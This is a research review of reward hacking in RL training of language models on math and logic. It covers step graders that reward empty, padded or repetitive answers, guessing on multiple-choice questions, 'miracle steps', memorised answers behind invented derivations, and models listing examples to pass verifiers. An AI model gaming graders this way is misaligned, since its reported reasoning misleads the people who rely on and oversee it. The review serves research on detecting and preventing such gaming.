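Training raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording the answers lowered it to 0.472. So 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395) depended on how the policy worded its answers.

The other 57%, which Tiwari and colleagues call the content component, is not necessarily better reasoning. The policy solved almost none of its training problems, so most of that content must have been wrong too. The 43% is also a rough estimate. The content component could include features that survive rewording, such as the number of steps, but rewording can also damage an answer, and the study reports no score for reworded answers from the untrained policy.

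The drop is much larger than one would expect from tests on ordinary solutions. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o alter thousands of existing solutions or their questions, and measured how the score from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork grader changed on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Qwen grader | Skywork grader |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
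| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style seems to have almost no effect on either grader's scores in this test. But as with language-model judges, a test on ordinary answers probably misses the particular phrasings that models learn during training. The Qwen grader's scores also hardly fell when the question was missing, which suggests it mostly checks whether the steps are consistent with one another.

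The graders ranked differently when Tiwari and colleagues searched directly for high-scoring text. They looked for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. With the small Skywork grader, the tokens raised the average reward on eight new flawed solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. These tokens were mostly connectives and formatting, such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377 with the larger Skywork grader, and fell from 0.287 to 0.245 with the Qwen grader. Yet the Qwen grader was the one that gave full marks to an empty sentence in training, so resistance to added text is poor evidence that a grader is safe to train against.

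These results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters and one set of very hard problems, a combination that favours shortcuts. The paper also gives conflicting results for solutions paired with the wrong question. According to the main text, Skywork reliably detects the mismatch, with most scores falling by about 0.8, and Qwen largely does not. In the appendix, the average fall is 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen, which would reverse the ranking.

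### Three ways to avoid solving the problem

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) had already seen policies stop solving problems under step rewards, and they traced each kind of failure to a cause. They trained their grader on PRM800K. On ProcessBench, which tests how well graders find the first error in a solution, it did slightly better than the best comparable grader in the published results.

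The first failure was planning without solving. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own reward and the rewards of all later steps. In one nine-step answer, the first three steps were planning and got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The other six tried to carry out the plan but contained errors, and all got negative credits. Training therefore made planning more likely and solving less likely. When asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12, a trained policy wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use and never calculated anything.

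The second failure was that the policy put the whole answer into one step. The software split answers into steps at blank lines, and an early version of the training subtracted a baseline, the average step reward of the other answers, once for every step. If two answers each have a total reward of 0.6 and the baseline is 0.1, an answer with two steps ends up with 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, while an answer with six steps ends up with 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The policy learned to leave out blank lines, so the grader gave one score to a long block of text. Cheng and colleagues removed this incentive by computing the baseline over tokens, with the same maximum length for every answer.

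In the third failure, the policy output only "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The grader scores each step without access to what follows, so it can't detect that the answer ends at "Thank you.", and the phrase isn't a mathematical error as a first line. This was the most common failure when step scores were the only reward. Cheng and colleagues consider it inevitable with graders of this design if training continues long enough. The collapse onto "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" in Tiwari and colleagues' later run looks like the same failure.

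### Replacing the sum with the minimum

To stop the policy from collecting points for planning, Cheng and colleagues made the worst step determine the credit. They multiplied each step's reward r_i by a weight that is larger for lower rewards:

r*_i = r_i × e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T).

As T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full reward and all the others get nothing. The researchers used T = 0.1. At that setting, step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of about 0.10, and scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give about 0.83. Ordinary training code can then add up the new rewards. In the nine-step example, every step now got negative credit, and the first wrong step got the most.

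Training was much more stable with the minimum than with the sum. With the sum, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, even when some problems also had an answer check. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum, the policy improved for more than 200 steps. The table gives the average over the same five benchmarks for the best saved version of each policy.

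| Starting model | Before training | Step scores only | Answer checks only | Step scores, with answer checks on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training with step scores also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the steps that answer checks alone needed.

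The column for step scores alone needs some caution because it shows each policy before its accuracy fell. In every run that used only step scores, Cheng and colleagues saw the share of correct answers drop sharply around training step 270 while the grader's reward rose. Deciding when to stop training therefore requires knowing the correct answers. The combined method's five-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also less solid than it looks, since 4.5 of the five points come from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. On Qwen2.5-7B, the lead is 3.8 points and more evenly spread.

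Checking final answers did not always prevent collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that combined them with answer checks, a few long, highly repetitive answers with correct final results appeared at training step 361. The verifier gave them full marks, and performance collapsed within five updates. Scoring such answers as wrong did not help much, because the policy began to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

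### When the policy writes more, and when it writes less

Other groups have found that step rewards can make answers either longer or shorter. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against two earlier types of step grader. In both runs the reward rose quickly, but the model's accuracy fell and its answers became long and almost entirely repetitive. This can also happen outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques of answers earned a process reward for matching human critiques. It learned to repeat one critique many times, and its verdicts on the answers got worse.

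*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* reports two simple ways of adding step scores to an answer check for math problems that include images. One added the average step score to the reward for a correct answer, and the other gave each step its own score. Both led to lower test accuracy than GRPO with the answer check alone, and the policy wrote fewer steps. The paper attributes this to the labels used to train the grader. After a first error, hardly any later step can lead to the right answer, so a grader trained on such examples learns to give late steps low scores in general. A policy can avoid these low scores by stopping early.

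Although the grader's scores were bad training targets, it remained good at picking the best of several answers throughout training. The paper therefore uses only sharp falls in the score. If an answer is correct but the score drops by 30% or more from one step to the next, the reward is 0.5 instead of 1. For example, a correct answer with step scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, because the score falls by 41% at the last step. Wrong answers always get 0, however high their step scores are. This method improved average performance on six benchmarks by 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for the answer check alone.

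Zhang, Shan and colleagues changed the grader instead. Theirs estimates h(t), the chance that step t is where the solution goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were sound. The chance that the whole solution is right is then

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)),

and each step earns log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards of all the steps add up to log S(T). No step can earn more than zero, which makes padding useless. The grader's training also pushes S(T) down for every solution with a wrong final answer, so the step scores have to agree with the outcome.

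A policy trained with this grader and no answer checks averaged 48.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for an ordinary step grader, 42.2% for Cheng and colleagues' minimum method, and 43.7% for answer checks alone. The training curves showed no sign of hacking. This is the best result so far for step scores without answer checks, though two of the benchmarks are AIME exams with only 30 problems each. A single empty remark could still earn close to the maximum score of zero if the grader detected no error in it, so the result needs longer runs to confirm it.

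### Why plausible wrong steps get high scores

A step grader rewards empty answers because of what it measures, but it rewards fluent wrong answers by mistake. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) that many of these mistakes come from unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because one error makes a solution wrong even if many correct steps come before it.

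Developers usually train step graders with cross-entropy loss, which is −ln s for a correct step with score s and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. If a grader can't distinguish correct steps from wrong ones, it minimises the average loss by scoring each step at the share of correct steps in its training data, 0.73. A mistake that the grader can't detect therefore gets a fairly high score.

On PRMBench, a test of step graders, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. This bias toward accepting steps is common, but GenPRM-7B, which writes out its reasoning before each verdict, accepted only 26% of the wrong steps. However, it also rejected nearly half of the correct ones.

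The proposed correction, PRISM, trains the grader on pairs of continuations of the same partial solution, one correct and one wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between their scores, as in a Bradley–Terry model. Existing labels supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the researchers used later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations. In a quadratic equation, for instance, stating the root is a wrong next step if the simplification hasn't been done yet. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs, and the grader was trained on them from easiest to hardest.

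| Version of the Qwen grader | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Extra data, usual loss | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairs from existing labels only | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Full PRISM training | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The extra data did little without the new loss, which supports the idea that scoring steps one at a time is part of the problem. PRISM also rejects three times as many correct steps as the original does. The added pairs may cause some of this, because they teach the grader that jumping ahead is wrong even when the result is true. PRISM balanced the two errors better across a range of thresholds, so a stricter threshold doesn't fully explain the improvement.

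Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues accept this trade because accepting wrong answers does more lasting damage. Suppose a share p of sampled answers is correct, and a grader accepts all of those and a share α of the wrong ones. If a system picks one of the accepted answers, the chance that it is correct approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as the number of samples grows. With p = 10% and α = 69.3%, the limit is 14%, and with α = 47.1% it is 19%. Rejecting correct answers only means that the system needs more samples. The formula is about selection, but training has a similar asymmetry, because a high score for a wrong step makes that step more likely.

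Better scores on a grader test led to only modest gains in training. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy scored 31.2% on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K when trained against the original grader, and 42.5% when trained against the grader corrected by PRISM. On MATH-500 its score rose from 14.2% to 15.8%, and on two harder benchmarks it fell slightly. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports the same results for the original grader, probably from the same run. It also reports that training this policy with answer checks led to 71.1% on GSM8K and 39.8% on MATH-500, far higher than with even the corrected grader.

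The damage depends heavily on the policy. One that already solves most problems has less to gain from a shortcut. When Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on the product of its step scores, it reached 61.0% on MATH-500, compared with 61.7% when trained with answer checks.

Their results also complicate the claim that summing step scores is the main cause of hacking. The small policy fell to 14.2% on MATH-500 when the scores were multiplied, so that extra steps could only lower the reward. It reached 34.0% with a method that credits each step with the sum of later scores but compares that sum with the average for the same problem. Comparing steps with one another may matter as much as how their scores are combined.

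### What step scores can add to an answer check

The first of two arguments for step scoring is that answer checks ignore the derivation. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), answer-based training raised accuracy on hard logic problems from 46.0% to 91.3%, but many of the correct answers still relied on invalid steps.

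Answer checks also provide no guidance when every attempt fails. Before training, Agrawal, Liu and Huang's 1.5-billion-parameter policy got every sampled answer wrong for 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% of those in a harder collection.

Step scores can help to rank failed attempts, provided that the policy isn't rewarded for their absolute value. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives the example of maximising (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The maximum is (1 + √5)/4 ≈ 0.81. The policy's solution assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 0.75, but its inequalities were plausible and its steps tidy, and the grader scored it 0.736. Wrong answers to the same problem scored 0.643 on average. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract that average from each wrong answer's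 score, which reduces this one's bonus to 0.093.

They added these adjusted scores to an answer check and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It reached 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% when trained with the answer check alone, even though the answer-check run used twice as many samples per problem. Without the subtraction, it reached 67.8%, so the step scores no longer helped when the policy was rewarded with them directly. The comparison doesn't count the compute needed to run the grader on every step.

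Agrawal, Liu and Huang propose a stricter method, VeriGate, which uses the step grader only when every answer in the group is wrong, and then uses relative step scores. With VeriGate, the small policy scored 41.6% on MATH-500, up from 39.8% with answer checks alone, and 27.7% on a set of AMC competition problems, up from 15.1%.

This limits the step grader to the problems where it is most needed, but those are also the problems where there is no correct answer to score above a fluent wrong one. In one test, VeriGate got 1.6% of answers right and the policy trained on the product of step scores got 1.7%. VeriGate's answers scored higher, 0.142 to 0.033, with a second step grader that neither policy had trained against. Agrawal, Liu and Huang take this as a sign of better reasoning, though the evidence still comes from a step grader.

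## What happens when only the final answer is checked?

A rule-based verifier checks only the final answer, so it avoids the weaknesses of step graders. But even if its verdicts are always correct, it gives the same reward whether the policy derives the right answer, remembers it, guesses it, or reaches it through two mistakes that cancel out. Training on these rewards can still favour sound reasoning if the other routes rarely succeed, but they often succeed on multiple-choice questions, and they succeed on competition problems more often than one might expect.

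### Guessing from a short list

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split the average reward into two parts:

P(reward) = P(sound) · P(right | sound) + P(unsound) · P(right | unsound).

The second part is the reward for unsound correct answers. For a question with n options, they model its last factor as

P(right | unsound) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where λ is the weight of random guessing and s is the chance that flawed reasoning still favours the right option, for instance because the others are obviously wrong. A pure guess (λ = 1) among four options therefore earns an average reward of 1/4, or 25%.

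Suppose a policy derives the right answer soundly in 20% of its attempts and guesses at random in the other 80%.

| Possible answers | Average reward for a guess | Share of rewarded answers that are guesses | Chance that eight guesses include a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true or false) | 50% | 67% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 29% | 57% |
| 1,000 (AIME, whole numbers from 0 to 999) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

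With four options, half of the rewarded answers are guesses. The last column covers questions that the policy can't solve at all. On an AIME problem, a GRPO group of eight guesses almost always gets no reward, so there is no update. On a four-option question, the group typically contains two correct guesses, each with an advantage of about 1.7, and the update reinforces whatever reasoning came before them.

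Some developers therefore avoid such questions. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes leaving out multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions. The developers also had the model guess answers to the remaining questions without reasoning, and removed any question it got right within eight tries. Random guessing alone would lead this filter to remove 90% of four-option questions.

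Guo and colleagues object that this discards useful training data, because a tempting wrong option exposes a misconception. They reduced the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to two options each, trained two models on them, and tested both on ten-option questions.

| Wrong option kept for training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Least tempting | 39.9% | 49.4% |
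| Random | 46.7% | 52.4% |
| Most tempting | 47.0% | 53.2% |

Obviously wrong options caused most of the harm, and the most tempting ones were barely better than random ones. Training on all ten original options produced even higher scores (50.1% and 58.6%). Guo and colleagues attribute much of that difference to the match between training and test formats, since accuracy fell whenever training and test questions had different numbers of options.

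Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied guessing on multiple-choice logic questions from a law school admission test. Training accuracy kept rising, but test accuracy fell from 45.6% to 44.3%. This is weak evidence of harm, since the loss is only about three questions out of 230. Stronger evidence came when they went back to the earlier version of the model and fine-tuned it on its own correct answers. Test accuracy reached 48.3% when they used a random selection of those answers, and 53.5% when they first filtered out the ones that appeared to be guesses.

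### Six kinds of unsound correct answer

A model can reach correct answers through unsound reasoning even on open-ended problems, where blind guessing almost never works. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 mathematics problems and rewarded only the final answer. They examined 680 of its solutions to 170 problems from four benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed solutions reached right answers, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics checked and revised it.

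| Kind | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero; the solution turns out to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the problem asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
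| Miracle steps | Solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct x = 73 on the next line | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true of the largest one | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the problem asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

The prime-number solution is a numerical coincidence, since its mistakes cancel and it still reaches 77. A single answer can also contain several kinds of flawed reasoning. One problem asked for all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a certain equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, then switched without explanation to the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, which is a miracle step. It checked this pair only for n = 1 and declared it the only solution. It also made an algebraic error that did not affect the result.

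These faults differ greatly in seriousness. A teacher might take off one point for an unchecked division by x, the most common fault, but would give little credit for a miracle step. A count of "unsound" answers therefore depends heavily on how strict the standard is.

### Answers without any reasoning

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer each problem without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. A random set of 64 possible answers to an AIME problem would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

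The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced miracle steps and 63% for those with other kinds of unsound correct answer. Mang and colleagues conclude that the model probably saw many of these answers before training and can jump to one when its derivation fails. They call the link to memorisation correlational, since easy problems, guessable answers and rough estimates could also contribute. The annotators had found only 21 miracle steps, so a handful of cases may account for the gap between 83% and 63%.

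One of their examples suggests that the model may have been estimating. The problem is about a game with up to 2,024 tokens, and the right answer is 809, close to two-fifths of that number. The model's other candidates included 506, 675, 1,012 and 1,518, which are a quarter, about a third, a half and three-quarters of 2,024. A model could produce such a list by trying simple fractions, without having seen the solution.

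For training, the source of the shortcut matters less than its success rate.

### Leading models on 32 selected problems

Mang and colleagues also gave 32 problems to four leading models of 2025. Each model answered each problem once, and people checked the solutions that ended in the right answer.

| Model | Right answers | Unsound among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 29 | 4 (13.8%) |
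| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (29.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 26 | 11 (42.3%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48.0%) |

The researchers chose problems on which models were likely to reason unsoundly, so these are not general error rates. Their own 4-billion-parameter model had reached the right answer to each problem at least once in 32 attempts, but always through unsound reasoning. The samples are also small. Four out of 29 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 30%, even on problems like these. The annotators noted that o4-mini tended to write very short solutions, which made its reasoning hard to assess and may have raised its rate.

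Most of the published examples are lapses of rigour. In a problem about two rectangles with four corners on one line, all the models failed to account for the different orders in which the corners could lie. In another, GPT-5 left out the case of a zero denominator. In a third, Gemini and Claude found a repeated value and concluded, without proof, that the whole sequence was periodic.

### Scoring whole solutions against a rubric

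As a remedy, Mang and colleagues propose a grader that scores the whole solution to each problem against a rubric written for that problem. They built it in three stages.

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric for each problem. The criteria target the six kinds of fault, for example by requiring an explicit link between steps, and any valid method can meet them.
2. Gemini scores a range of solutions against the rubrics, from 0 to 10. People later checked 1,320 of these scores and disagreed with only 19.
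3. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learns to reproduce the scores. Its reward is 1 − |its score − Gemini's score|/10.

The resulting grader was better at spotting unsound answers than a step grader or a language model given only a description of the six kinds. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for the step grader and 0.55 for the language model. Still, 17.6% of the answers to which the resulting grader gave full marks were unsound.

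The main experiment trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems for 200 steps, one with the answer check and one with the rubric grader. Gemini then judged whether solutions with a correct final answer were also sound. The table shows the share of AIME 2024 problems that each model solved at least once in 1,024 tries.

| Reward in training | Right final answer | Right answer with a sound solution |
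|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric grader | 83.9% | 62.6% |

Of 30 problems, the number with at least one sound solution rose from 8 to about 19. The first column is a poor measure of ability with so many tries. A program that guessed random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would get the right answer to an AIME problem within 1,024 tries 64% of the time, which is more than the policy trained on answers achieved.

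Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions that leave more room for small slips.

### One model in three roles

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the grader, and judged the final results. The rubric-trained policy might therefore have learned to write what Gemini rates highly. Mang and colleagues tested this by having people check about 860 correct answers from the two policies.

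| | Trained on answers | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that people checked | 403 | 457 |
| Unsound according to people | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |
| Sound according to people, but Gemini rejected them | 41 of 251 (16%) | 52 of 304 (17%) |
| Unsound according to people, but Gemini accepted them | 8 of 152 (5%) | 1 of 153 (1%) |

Gemini was slightly too strict, about equally with both policies. It wrongly accepted more unsound solutions from the policy trained on answers, and the effect of this error grows with the number of tries, because one accepted solution counts as success. If a policy produces 20 solutions to a problem with correct answers but unsound reasoning, and Gemini accepts each with a probability of 5%, it will accept at least one about two times in three. Such mistakes would have raised the score of the policy trained on answers, so they are unlikely to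 explain the rise from 26.7% to 62.6%.

With the remedy, the share of correct answers that people found unsound fell only from 38% to 33%, far less than the 71% fall in miracle steps. This is partly because the mix of faults changed, and partly because Mang and colleagues counted the kinds of fault only in answers that Gemini had not given full marks under the rubric. That count leaves out the unsound answers that the rubric can't catch, and training on rubric scores encourages a policy to produce more of them.

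The experiment also does not separate the benefit of the rubrics from the benefit of learning from Gemini, a much stronger model than the policy. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this. To separate the two, they would have needed Gemini to score solutions step by step without rubrics, which they could not afford because it would have taken about 200 calls per problem instead of one.

### The case that answer rewards teach sound reasoning

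Researchers disagree about whether training on final answers nevertheless improves reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that it does, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning.

Let p be the share of answers with sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that such an answer is right, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

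sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ,

unsound: −p(α − β)/σ.

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes sound reasoning more likely on average, even though the verifier doesn't check the reasoning.

The proof is correct, but it treats all unsound answers as one group. Most of them end in a wrong number, which lowers the group's average. A shortcut in this group that usually works can still do very well, as an invented example shows.

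| Kind of answer | Share of samples | Right final answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 20% | 90% | +1.28 |
| Recalled answer with an invented derivation | 10% | 95% | +1.38 |
| Failed attempt | 70% | 5% | −0.56 |

Unsound answers average −0.32 here, as the theorem requires, yet training reinforces the recalled answers more strongly than the sound derivations. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail, since a bias from earlier training may happen to produce right answers, and GRPO could then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

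Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) do better than their starting models on a single try, but the starting models catch up when both get many tries. They inferred that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues, whose experiments respond to this finding, argue that the starting models catch up partly by reaching correct answers through unsound reasoning. In one of their examples, the untrained Qwen2.5-32B had to find a bound for the diagonals of a family of rhombuses. It assumed that every rhombus was a square and still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

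Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K answers is both right and soundly reasoned. If D of G sampled answers meet both conditions, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The usual measure, Pass@K, replaces D with the number of right answers. Names are no guide here, because the "CoT-Pass@1" in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) checks only the final answer.

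Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model that another group had trained on mathematics with answer rewards. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the starting model caught up in Pass@K as K increased, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead in CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam appeared after the starting model's training data ended. On MATH-500 and AMC23 the difference was small, and on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement.

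They also repeated the training themselves and tracked the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning. It rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, when the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of those answers still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of sound reasoning.

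A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters judged the soundness of each answer three times. The trained model kept its lead even when an answer needed three favourable verdicts to count as sound. The researchers checked the verdicts by hand only on selected difficult problems. Repeating the judgement removes random errors, but the judge may well miss the same flaw every time.

*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) interprets similar evidence more cautiously. It reports that answer rewards made solutions to school arithmetic problems more coherent from one step to the next, particularly on problems that the model learned to solve. The paper does not treat this as proof of better mathematics, because an argument can be invalid even if its steps are coherent.

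### The case that they need not

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's answer depends at all on its written reasoning and whether a reader could follow that reasoning to the answer.

The first measure is the causal importance of reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k of the answer that it gave after the full reasoning. They then compute

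CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where the sum runs over all cut-off points, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence. A value near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

The second measure is the sufficiency of reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

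In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained separately on 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzle, using GRPO with rewards based only on the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the other tasks.

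To test whether the reasoning had helped, Yu and colleagues trained the model again on the same tasks without letting it reason. The version without reasoning was on average 5 points more accurate on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but 18 points less accurate on the other tasks.

The written reasoning sometimes became a template response. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki, ended up replacing its reasoning with "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions. An answer check can't penalise this when the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning.

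Neither measure tests whether reasoning is valid. The unsound derivation of 77 could score well on both, since a model might depend on it and a reader who followed it would reach the same number. If a model can solve a puzzle without writing out the steps, its written reasoning scores low on causal importance. The model has done nothing wrong, but the reasoning is useless as an explanation of its answer.

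### Whether the two findings conflict

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Wen and colleagues had a judge look for errors in a 32-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition problems, while Yu and colleagues tested, mostly on puzzles, whether much smaller models relied on their reasoning. Where the subject matter overlaps, the results agree. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Model size may matter too, since sufficiency generally improved with a 7-billion-parameter model, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended low on both measures for most tasks.

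The theorem can also explain the puzzles. Both advantages contain the factor α − β, which measures how much sound reasoning improves the chance of a right answer. If a model can find the answer equally well without sound reasoning, α equals β and both advantages are zero, so answer rewards don't encourage it. The factor is large on difficult mathematics, where answer rewards do encourage sound reasoning.

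Wen and colleagues state their theorem for any prompt, but it does not hold in general because its assumption depends on the prompt. The assumption is weakest for questions with few answer options, problems the model has memorized, and puzzles it can solve immediately. Even where the assumption holds, the theorem allows a shortcut that produces correct answers to become more common alongside sound solutions. This is consistent with the results of Mang and colleagues, who trained a model by checking only its final answers. People judged the solutions behind 38% of its correct answers to be unsound.

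## How often do trained models take these shortcuts?

Published rates range from 0% to 96% of answers, depending on the task, the grader, the definition of a shortcut, and whether researchers planted the loophole or found it in an existing grader. Reinforcement fine-tuning made shortcuts far more common in some experiments and did not change their frequency in others.

### What a rate depends on

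How often AI agents, which use tools and edit files as well as writing answers, take shortcuts varies widely by task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classed the agents' final solutions as reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. The rate was 82.5% on one family of tasks and 16.3% on another. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), software-repair agents had to find the shortcut themselves, and they retrieved an existing solution in only 4.32% of attempts.

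The shortcut rate also depends on the denominator. If a policy gives 100 answers, gets 40 right and reaches 10 of those 40 by a shortcut, the rate is 10% of all answers but 25% of right answers. The rate also depends on how a shortcut is defined, as it did for unsound correct answers in mathematics. The rate at which a judge accepts empty answers measures the judge rather than the policy.

Even an accurate rate doesn't show that training caused the shortcuts unless it is compared with the rate for the same model before training or for a copy trained with a better grader.

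### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, states which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a short general rule that separates them. In the paper's smallest illustration, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is a one-line logic program:

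eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

In words, a train goes east if it has a red car. The shortcut is to repeat the labels from the question:

eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).

A verifier that checks only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly accepts both.

Helff and colleagues tell them apart by running each answer again on a renamed copy of the puzzle, a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. In the copy, train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2 and the cars get new names, but colours and other properties stay the same. The rule still picks out the train with the red car, but the list fails because it names trains that no longer exist. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one.

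The test needs only the answer, so it works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning outsiders can't see. It also catches lists that look like general rules. On one puzzle, for example, GPT-5 wrote a rule that required a train to have one of several cars identified by name. The test can still undercount shortcuts, because a rule that picks out each train by its particular mix of colours and lengths would still hold after the renaming, even if it would fail on any new train.

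### Which models listed the examples

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles across 20 levels of difficulty. Helff and colleagues collected one answer per puzzle from 16 models, counting each setting of reasoning effort as a separate model.

| Model | Shortcuts on all 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts on the hardest 250 | Genuine rules on the hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
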